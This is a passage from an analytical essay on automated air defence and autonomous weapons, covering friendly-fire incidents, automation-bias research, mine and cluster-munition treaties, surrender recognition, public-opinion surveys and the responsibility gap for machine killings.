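The board attributed the mistakes partly to a "largely automatic" way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile. At that ratio, misreading one flight in 4,500 as a missile would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones. The two mistaken shootdowns were a tiny share of the 41,000 flights but nearly a fifth of all engagements.

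The board also mentioned a case in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### How Patriot crews came to trust the machine

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear warheads. Once someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer did nearly everything else. That was reasonable for nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning jets. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it.

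In 1991, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left people too little time to work through each engagement. The Army was pleased with the results and changed its practice afterwards. Hawley had heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

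Patriot crews had few ways to intervene selectively. Hawley writes that in automatic mode they could not adjust the engagement logic during a battle, so they could either let the whole process run or interrupt it.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had also shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills, did not cover this, and the Army often gave important posts to inexperienced soldiers. One inquiry said the system was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

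According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), another cause was that the officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and their ability to track everything else in the air had declined.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of work. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the console.

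### The clock error at Dhahran

An operator who can stop a shot may be no help when the weapon fails to detect its target. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes this to an error in how the computer kept time.

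The system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits, so each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was 0.3433 seconds.

To confirm a Scud, the radar searched a small region of sky, called the range gate, where the missile should appear next. GAO calculated that the error had moved this region by 687 metres, which is the shift for a missile flying at 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. Both distances are several times the 137-metre shift, reached after about 20 hours, at which GAO expected the system to lose its target.

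The Army had received Israeli data on the problem two weeks before the attack. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that meant. Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

GAO does not say whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. It probably made little difference, since the computer was searching the wrong place and had no track for the crew to approve. The crew could have prevented the failure by restarting the computer, but nobody had told them when to do it.

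### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers had authorised the attack, and Aegis did not select the airliner automatically.

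The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the ship's recorded data. The airliner had been climbing along a civilian route and sending a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had probably left the identification equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a military code from another aircraft there.

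Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the error largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to misread correct data. The design made misreading easier, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A sailor had to compare successive altitude figures on a small readout during a gun battle, with about four minutes to identify the aircraft. Fogarty recommended a better display of altitude.

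The crew of the Vincennes relied too much on one another's reports, whereas the Patriot crews relied too much on their computer. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved the airliner, because a person approved the attack on it.

### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured more than a dozen others during an exercise at Lohatla. The gun can operate automatically, and early press reports suggested a software fault. The accident still appears in lists of deaths caused by autonomous weapons.

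In January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that the inquiry had found a mechanical failure involving a small broken pin. If that is right, the gun swung round because a part failed, not because its computer chose the soldiers as a target, so the accident is poor evidence about machines selecting targets. It does show how little a nearby operator can do, since the two barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second.

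### When people chose the target

Human decisions also cause friendly fire. Late on 21 December 2024 (UTC), the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew ejected safely. About a minute later the ship fired at a second jet, but the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it.

Houthi forces had been firing drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's team mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the captain decided to shoot, and the Navy's investigation found that decision wrong given the information he had.

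The equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly was faulty, and so was the data link between ships and aircraft. The team changed shifts as the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know the identification system had failed, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared as "unknown", and the operators believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

After a pilot radioed, "Stop shooting at us," the carrier group's watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire, Air Force Times reported. The operators had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

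Investigators found that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also listed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not press their doubts strongly enough. Officials later said that the identification fault also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown.

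On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's initial statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences, a phrase that suggests a ground-based missile system. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that suspicion soon moved to a Kuwaiti fighter.

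An unnamed American official told The Wall Street Journal that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. Another official told the newspaper that this happened soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Central Command declined to comment while it investigated, so the claim about the pilot's role relies on anonymous officials.

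On 4 December 2026, another American pilot had to eject from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

| Case | Who or what triggered the shot | What the equipment indicated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain approved it | Correctly, a climbing aircraft with a civilian code | 290 dead |
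| Dhahran, 1991 | Nobody fired | No confirmed target | 28 dead |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew launched | An anti-radiation missile, with no friendly code | 2 dead |
| F/A-18, 2003 | An automatic launch after an order to make ready, or an order to fire | A ballistic missile | 1 dead |
| Lohatla, 2007 | A mechanical failure, by the official account | No target selection involved, by the same account | 9 dead |
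| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain decided | Unknown aircraft, while the identification system was failing | One jet lost, no deaths |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a fighter pilot | Not public | Three jets lost, no deaths |

### Why the operators did not catch the errors

Lack of time, the usual explanation, only partly fits these cases. The Tornado's attackers had a minute, and those who shot down the airliner had several. The Gettysburg's failure lasted longer still, because nobody ordered a cease-fire even after a pilot had said what was happening. Operators who have time still need a reason to doubt what they believe and information that could confirm the doubt.

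People also become less attentive during long periods of monitoring. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half-hour. A Patriot operator may wait for weeks, then have to judge whether the system's first serious alarm is real.

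The US Army and Navy dealt with this differently. Paul Scharre, who compares the two in *Army of None* (2018), writes that the Navy's Aegis crews treat automation as a set of tools for carrying out the captain's plan. They write and test their own rules for what the system may engage, and they must turn a physical key before a missile can leave the ship. In a 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita likewise contrast the Army's Patriot crews, who relied on automation, with the Navy's greater emphasis on human judgement.

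This is decent evidence that organisation affects control, since both systems can run automatically. But the Navy's way does not guarantee good judgement, because the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both carried Aegis. The comparison is also uneven, because a cruiser has a large team and several sources of information, while the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado barely had a working link to its headquarters.

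After 2003, the Army added checks to the chain of command and used cases like the shootdowns to teach soldiers to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer.

### Bode and Watts on nominal control

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems from open sources and closely studied several failures, including the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020. They asked what supervisors could know and do, which is a better test of control than whether an operator was present.

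Bode and Watts argue that real control requires an operator who understands how the system selects targets, understands the surrounding situation, and has the time and ability to question what the machine proposes. Automation has weakened all of these conditions. The operator does less, but the job is harder because it is mostly catching rare errors in a process that they can't see well. Bode and Watts conclude that control has often become nominal.

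They also claim that armed forces, which have run such systems for decades, have gradually defined through their routines how much human involvement counts as acceptable. In their view, states can then present this standard at the Geneva talks as adequate, even though no one ever debated it. The claim is that officials come to regard the practice as normal, not that it has become law.

Their method can't establish how often control fails, because they chose accidents for close study and public material about a system's design shows little about what its crew routinely does. Some of their cases also involve people making bad decisions with fairly manual equipment. Iranian investigators, for example, said that the crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner had moved their launcher and failed to realign it.

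Still, Hawley reached a similar view of Patriot with far better access. The claim about norms is also plausible, because the Pentagon's directive exempts operator-supervised defences from senior review regardless of how good the supervision is. It is harder to show that old practice led states to accept a low standard, since they might have preferred one anyway.

### Experiments on automation bias

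Laboratory studies can test whether people defer to machines, because researchers know which answers are wrong. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

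People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also mattered.

This suggests that a short course might make operators worse by teaching them just enough to trust the system. But the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, and they did not have to watch a weapon for hours. The study is therefore better evidence about attitudes to advice than about supervision in war.

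In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated something closer to a decision to kill. To make the stakes feel real, they first showed participants pictures of civilians harmed in drone strikes. Participants then briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians and decided whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50.

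The result is striking because random advice contains no information. However, the task was deliberately hard, so people had good reason to be unsure. They also had no chance to learn over weeks that the robot was unreliable, as a crew might with its own equipment.

Professional training may not stop people from following a machine's bad advice. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six diagnostic cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training about AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. The trial was small and tested medical decisions, but its participants were experts with far more time than a missile crew.

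Machines also mislead people when they fail to report something. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, 59 per cent of those using it responded correctly, compared with 97 per cent of those who watched the instruments without an aid. The Gettysburg's operators similarly took the missing friendly marks as information when the system had failed.

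### Setting limits instead of approving shots

Defenders of operator-supervised weapons can reply that these findings concern the wrong kind of supervision, because human control lies mostly in the decisions made beforehand. The crew of a Phalanx gun decides when to switch it on, in which direction it may fire and which speeds count as a threat. During a raid, the crew is not expected to approve each shot, but it stops the gun if something is clearly wrong.

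Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). They say "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and close management, which becomes unworkable as machines gain autonomy. They propose a standard modelled on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, sets limits and accepts a level of risk, then lets subordinates decide how to act. The commander still has to monitor what happens.

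The analogy with subordinates is weak in one respect. Mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the purpose, and a lieutenant who sees that an order no longer serves that purpose is expected to adapt. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to the question of whether machines can meet several of its principles. The Patriot battery in 2003 applied its criteria to a descending Tornado without understanding why commanders wanted the battery there.

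Setting limits is still a real form of control if the people responsible understand the limits and can change them. An Aegis captain who writes a rule for low, fast objects from the north has made a specific decision. Patriot crews had much less influence over the broad criteria that matched the Tornado. Narrower criteria, or a return route planned around the batteries, might have saved the aircraft without anyone having to react faster.

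Approving every shot also has drawbacks. After White's death, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Luckily, no more missiles came, but Hawley says the rule practically took the units out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask.

How useful a supervisor's power to stop the weapon is depends on how many real missiles are attacking. Suppose, with invented rates, that an operator stops 80 per cent of mistaken engagements but also wrongly stops 2 per cent of correct ones. In Iraq in 2003, with nine real missiles and two mistaken engagements, that operator would on average have saved 1.6 aircraft and let through about 0.2 missiles. In a raid of 1,000 missiles with two mistaken engagements, the operator would still save 1.6 aircraft on average but would let 20 missiles through.

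One could therefore use automatic mode only against ballistic missiles and require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. Hawley's early work supports that division. But White died when batteries whose automatic mode was limited to ballistic missiles responded to one that did not exist, so the division works only if targets are classified correctly. The Defense Science Board's safe corridors would have given some protection that did not depend on the computer or on an operator doubting it.

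A stop button adds little unless the operator has a source of information that does not fail along with the weapon's own, such as a second radar of a different type or a working line to air traffic controllers. The operator also needs permission to hold fire when in doubt, and practice with cases where the machine is wrong. A military can check each of these before it deploys a system, and weapons reviewers could ask for the results. The label "operator-supervised" does not show whether any of them is in place.

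## Whether it matters that the target is a person

Soldiers rarely stay to supervise the mines they lay, so since 1907 governments have limited mines and similar weapons by other means, mostly by controlling how long they stay dangerous. The resulting treaties are good evidence of what states will accept from weapons that their targets set off. The treaties set very different rules for weapons triggered by a person and weapons triggered by a ship or a tank.

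### What the treaties allow

At The Hague in 1907, governments concluded that they could not ban contact mines at sea and agreed to restrict them instead. Besides the one-hour limit on unanchored mines, the treaty, published in the State Department's diplomatic papers, requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. Navies may not lay mines off an enemy's coast merely to intercept merchant ships. They must also do their best to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and must warn shipowners when they stop watching a minefield.

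The treaty also forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after they have missed. The rule was simple when torpedoes ran in a straight line, but a homing torpedo that passes a frigate may turn and attack it again, or find another ship. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by a group of experts, adapts the rule by requiring torpedoes to sink or become harmless at the end of their run.

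The 1907 treaty applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a law article on the treaty, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war and does not cover modern influence mines, but has shaped customary law.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), which covers mines used on land, requires anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or rockets to destroy themselves. No more than 10 per cent may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines, these limits would allow up to 1,000 that had not destroyed themselves after a month and up to 10 that still worked after four months.

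Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand can do without these mechanisms if they mark and fence the area, watch it to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving. Mines that throw fragments in one direction need no fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close and someone watches the area. The protocol thus allows human supervision to replace a timer.

The rules for mines aimed at vehicles are much looser. Those delivered by aircraft or guns need a self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no limit on how often these may fail.

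In 1997 most states decided that limiting mines aimed at people was not enough, and banned them. The treaty's preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes the victims as mostly "innocent and defenceless civilians". The ban does not cover a mine that a soldier sets off by remote control. A charge that sprays steel balls across a path is therefore legal when a soldier watches the path and presses a switch, but the same charge is illegal when a tripwire sets it off.

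Whether a mine counts as anti-personnel or anti-vehicle depends on what its designers intended. Some anti-vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tries to lift or tamper with the mine. Austria's declaration on the 1996 protocol, in the Dutch government's treaty database, states that such a device does not make the mine anti-personnel, and the 1997 treaty contains a similar exclusion. A legal anti-vehicle mine can therefore kill a person who tries to remove it.

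The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive charges, called submunitions, but exempts some that find their own targets. Britain reproduced the terms of this exemption in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), a schedule to its own law. An exempt weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. Each submunition must also be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

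The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each is designed to detect and engage "a single target object" and meets certain other conditions. Legal commentators cited by the ICRC think "object" refers to vehicles and equipment rather than people. The American CBU-105 does not qualify for this exemption because it carries 40 target-seeking warheads, called skeets. The treaty separately exempts munitions designed only for air defence.

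| Treaty | Limit on time | Fail-safe | Where people are the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907, sea mines and torpedoes | One hour for unanchored mines | Harmless after breaking loose or missing | No separate rule |
| 1996, land mines | 30 and 120 days for anti-personnel mines outside fenced areas | Self-destruction and a backup | Stricter than for vehicles |
| 1997, anti-personnel mines | None, because the ban is total | None | Banned, while anti-vehicle mines stay legal |
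| 2008, cluster munitions | None in figures | Electronic self-destruction and deactivation | The exemption refers only to an "object" |

Governments have tolerated weapons that find ships and vehicles on their own, provided the weapons stop working when they should. They have been strictest about weapons triggered by a person's presence or contact, mainly because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier's footstep from a child's and may still be there years later.

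This is a weaker precedent for banning drones that target soldiers than it first appears, because a drone with a camera might recognise a uniform, and its battery will run out within the hour. The ICRC also points to bans on blinding lasers and on using exploding bullets against people. These bans protect people from unusually cruel injuries, however the target is selected, so they have little bearing on autonomy.

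### The states that left the mine ban

The mine ban had 162 parties in November 2026. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it in 2025 and 2026, the first states to do so. They cited the growing threat from neighbouring Russia, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from Polish manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the Finnish decision to Russia's military build-up on NATO's northern flank.

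The Polish government cited Ukraine's experience to argue that leaving the treaty on anti-personnel mines would help to defend the country. According to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International replied that nobody had presented data showing that these mines stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. The article also cites military experts who say that whole belts of obstacles slowed the Russians. Such belts usually include mines, so the mines may have helped, but their separate contribution is hard to measure.

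Ukraine is still a party to the treaty because a state that is at war when its notice period ends cannot leave until the war is over. It declared the treaty suspended instead. The *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the campaign against mines, calls this unlawful and has documented Ukraine producing and using new mines, including some that are 3D-printed and some that are dropped by drones.

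Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty in May 2026, during an armed conflict. Until then it had given its security situation as a reason for staying out, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

The five states that left are still bound by the 1996 protocol, but its limits are less reassuring at the scale Poland plans. If Poland laid all 15 million mines outside fenced areas, and they barely met the protocol's standard, 15,000 would still work after 120 days. Soldiers can fence a border minefield in peacetime, but fencing one under fire is difficult.

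The departing states left because of Russia, not because mines had become better at recognising civilians. A ban on drones that hunt soldiers would come under the same pressure, probably from some of the same governments. The ICRC itself observes that military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do.

### Sentry guns

South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006, is the usual example of an autonomous weapon aimed at people. The fixed gun uses cameras and an infrared sensor to detect people approaching the border with North Korea. According to published descriptions, it can ask for a password and recognise raised arms as surrender.

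Accounts of the gun's modes conflict. A 2008 study for the US Navy's research office described an automatic mode in which the gun could fire without a human decision. In 2010 the manufacturer told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the gun could not fire automatically at what it detected and that soldiers decided whether to fire. Sheehan (2025), in *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*, calls the gun capable of engaging threats autonomously, but this does not establish that the South Korean army has ever let it fire by itself. No public record shows that the gun has shot anyone.

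A second South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, is better evidence of what armies want. An engineer at its manufacturer, DoDaam, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically. All its customers asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake, so the company added a password that an operator must enter before the gun can fire. Israel's remotely operated guns along the Gaza fence also rely on soldiers who watch video and give the order to fire.

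These armies were guarding known ground with fixed guns and were determined to keep people out, yet they still wanted a person to approve each shot. This is good evidence of caution, but only where a soldier at a screen has time to decide. A password requirement is also easy to remove in wartime.

### Reported attacks on people

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that armed drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters there the year before. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. News organisations widely reported this as the first time a robot had hunted people by itself.

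The panel's wording does not support that headline. It does not specify which weapon hit which target, and "remotely" fits a piloted drone better than an autonomous one. The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence, such as recovered software or video, that would show whether the claim is true.

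Reports from Ukraine leave similar doubts. Sheehan repeats a claim that seven Russian V2U drones, which Ukrainian intelligence says can find targets by themselves, attacked a civilian area in 2025. Nobody has established whether the drones chose the place, an operator sent them there, or their software misidentified what it detected. If an operator deliberately sent them against civilians, the attack was a war crime like any other deliberate attack on civilians.

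In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers two years earlier. Ten drones reportedly took part, killed "a couple" of Russians and also attacked a tank. A Ukrainian manufacturer said the drones had no link to an operator after launch and would attack everything they found in the area. If so, people chose the area and time of the attack, but software chose the victims. The account comes from an industry that sells such drones, and no independent evidence confirms it. An allegation later in 2026 that an autonomous Russian weapon had killed three people in Ukraine also remains unproven.

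Mines are much better documented. A soldier who drops an anti-personnel mine from a drone chooses the place, and whoever walks past triggers the explosion. Russia's POM-3 mine has a seismic sensor that detects footsteps, and it reportedly destroys itself within about a day. The 1997 treaty, which Russia never joined, prohibits such a mine even if it meets the 1996 time limits.

### Recognising surrender, wounds and civilians

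A fighter's legal status can change within seconds. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It covers anyone who is recognised, or in the circumstances "should be recognized", as being in that condition.

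The words "should be recognized" matter when a machine attacks, since an army could argue that nobody could have recognised a surrender because no person was watching. The reply is that the army chose to use an unwatched weapon where soldiers were likely to give up.

Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier who bends to lay down a rifle and then raises both hands may look nearly the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy for help. An infantryman may also misjudge these soldiers, but can shout an order, wait and look again.

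Even a good recognition rate may not be enough to protect surrendering soldiers. Suppose software correctly recognises 95 per cent of them and attacks everyone else it detects. If 1 soldier in a trench of 100 is surrendering, it attacks 99 fighters and, on average, 0.05 surrendering soldiers. If the defence collapses and 90 surrender while 10 fight on, it attacks 10 fighters and, on average, 4.5 surrendering soldiers, so nearly a third of the people it attacks are protected by law. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the weapon attacks far more protected people once its side starts to win.

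Using many such weapons could also break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks this could happen if an army sent out swarms that could not recognise surrender, because one drone after another would strike soldiers who were already helpless.

Soldiers can surrender to a machine when a person is watching through it. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on the island of Faylaka waved white cloths at an American drone that was directing a battleship's guns. Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone, and in July 2025 one of its brigades announced that it had captured soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Operators controlled these machines and could understand what the soldiers meant.

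Engineers could add a surrender signal that every weapon would recognise, such as a particular gesture or a radio beacon. Soldiers who wanted to surrender would have to know the signal, and an unconscious soldier could not give it. Attackers could also misuse it by pretending to surrender in order to kill an enemy, which is already a war crime. A human guard who suspects such a trick can keep a weapon trained on the prisoner without firing.

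A civilian's protection from attack raises a different difficulty, because it can depend on motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for profit remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy can be a lawful target during the act. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Soldiers often cannot tell the motive either, but they can draw on what they know about the village, the hour and the person's behaviour.

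Defenders of the weapons can fairly object that this standard is stricter than the one for artillery. Gunners fire at trenches they cannot see, and nobody can surrender to a shell in flight, yet the law does not forbid artillery for that reason. The objection works for a single strike on a trench where no one has shown any sign of surrendering. It is less convincing for a drone that attacks people one at a time at close range, because that drone takes the place of an infantryman, who would have had to accept their surrender.

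### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at tanks

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people because it has difficulty imagining a realistic combat situation in which using one would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It also argues that a ban would work best now, before anti-personnel versions exist, though it acknowledges that anti-personnel mines are an exception. If even one of the reports from Ukraine is true, that opportunity is already passing.

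The main counter-argument is that most military objects have people inside them. A torpedo that sinks a frigate may kill 200 sailors, while a small drone that recognises soldiers may kill one. If a machine may select and attack a frigate, it seems odd to forbid it to do the same to a soldier.

The ICRC argues that a tank's legal status is more stable than a person's. That justifies treating the two differently, but it doesn't show that a tank crew's lives matter less, and the ICRC doesn't claim that they do.

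People can also escape a weapon that targets objects by leaving the object. A crew that abandons a tank no longer matches the target profile of a weapon that looks for tanks, and sailors in a lifeboat do not have the acoustic signature of a frigate. A soldier on foot cannot escape this way, because the profile describes the soldier's own body. The law similarly allows a pilot to shoot down an aircraft but forbids attacking crew who parachute from it in distress, and it protects shipwrecked sailors even if their ship was a lawful target. This argument is weaker for aircraft and submarines, whose crews may have no time to get out.

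Some targets are hard to classify as either people or objects. A weapon that homed on the flash or shape of machine guns would attack an object that is military by nature, but it would kill whoever was holding the gun. The ICRC's proposed wording would probably count this as targeting a person, because it covers any target profile that "otherwise represents" one. Motorcycles, which soldiers in Ukraine use for assaults, are also hard to separate from their riders, but the ICRC would exclude them as targets anyway because they are not military by nature.

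Even the Pentagon's directive treats people as a special case, requiring senior approval for supervised defensive weapons if they select human targets. This rule makes officials examine such weapons more closely but doesn't ban them. The difficulty of recognizing surrender and civilian status perhaps justifies at least that much scrutiny.

### What surveys show about public conscience

Campaigners often cite opinion surveys because the Martens clause refers to the dictates of public conscience. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about fully autonomous weapons. Fifty-five per cent were opposed, 26 per cent were in favour, and the rest were unsure. The often-quoted figure of 68 per cent opposed leaves out the unsure (55 ÷ 81).

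The polling company Ipsos has run larger surveys for opponents of the weapons. In late 2020 it questioned nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries, and 62 per cent opposed using the weapons in war while 21 per cent supported it. Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. Mentioning moral implications may have made some of them more likely to oppose the weapons.

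In the 2018 round, 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed the weapons. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. A large minority of all respondents, about 40 per cent (0.66 × 0.61), therefore shared the moral objection.

Experiments show that opinions about these weapons change with the circumstances. In two experiments with Americans, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that people became more willing to develop the weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans'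 support depended significantly on how error-prone they thought the weapons were compared with weapons that people operate. There was only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more likely to be opposed.

These results fit the argument about errors better than the argument that a machine must never choose whom to kill. We would not expect people who held the second view firmly to change their minds when the weapon became safer or saved their own side's soldiers. But the participants were all Americans answering questions about imagined weapons, and a respondent can think an act wrong and still accept it to save lives.

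None of this establishes what the Martens clause requires, since the clause does not specify how to measure public conscience. Stable majorities in many countries give governments a decent political reason to negotiate, but they are poor evidence of a settled moral rule if a sentence about protecting troops can change people's answers.

The surveys also barely address human targets. Ipsos described weapons that attack "targets" without saying whether these were missiles, tanks or soldiers, so respondents had to imagine which. An experiment could test how much the difference matters to people by describing the same weapon to everyone and varying only whether it attacked a missile, a crewed tank or a soldier on foot.

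## Who answers when such a weapon kills the wrong people

Many opponents of autonomous weapons also worry that nobody would answer for the weapons' mistakes. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft makes no error. It has reasons for the attack, such as the trouble of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to try instead and argues roughly as follows:

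1. Fighting justly requires that someone can bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths that occur.
2. The programmers can't, because the machine learns and makes choices they neither predicted nor controlled. They may also have warned the buyer that it could hit the wrong targets.
3. The commanding officer can't, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
4. The machine can't, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
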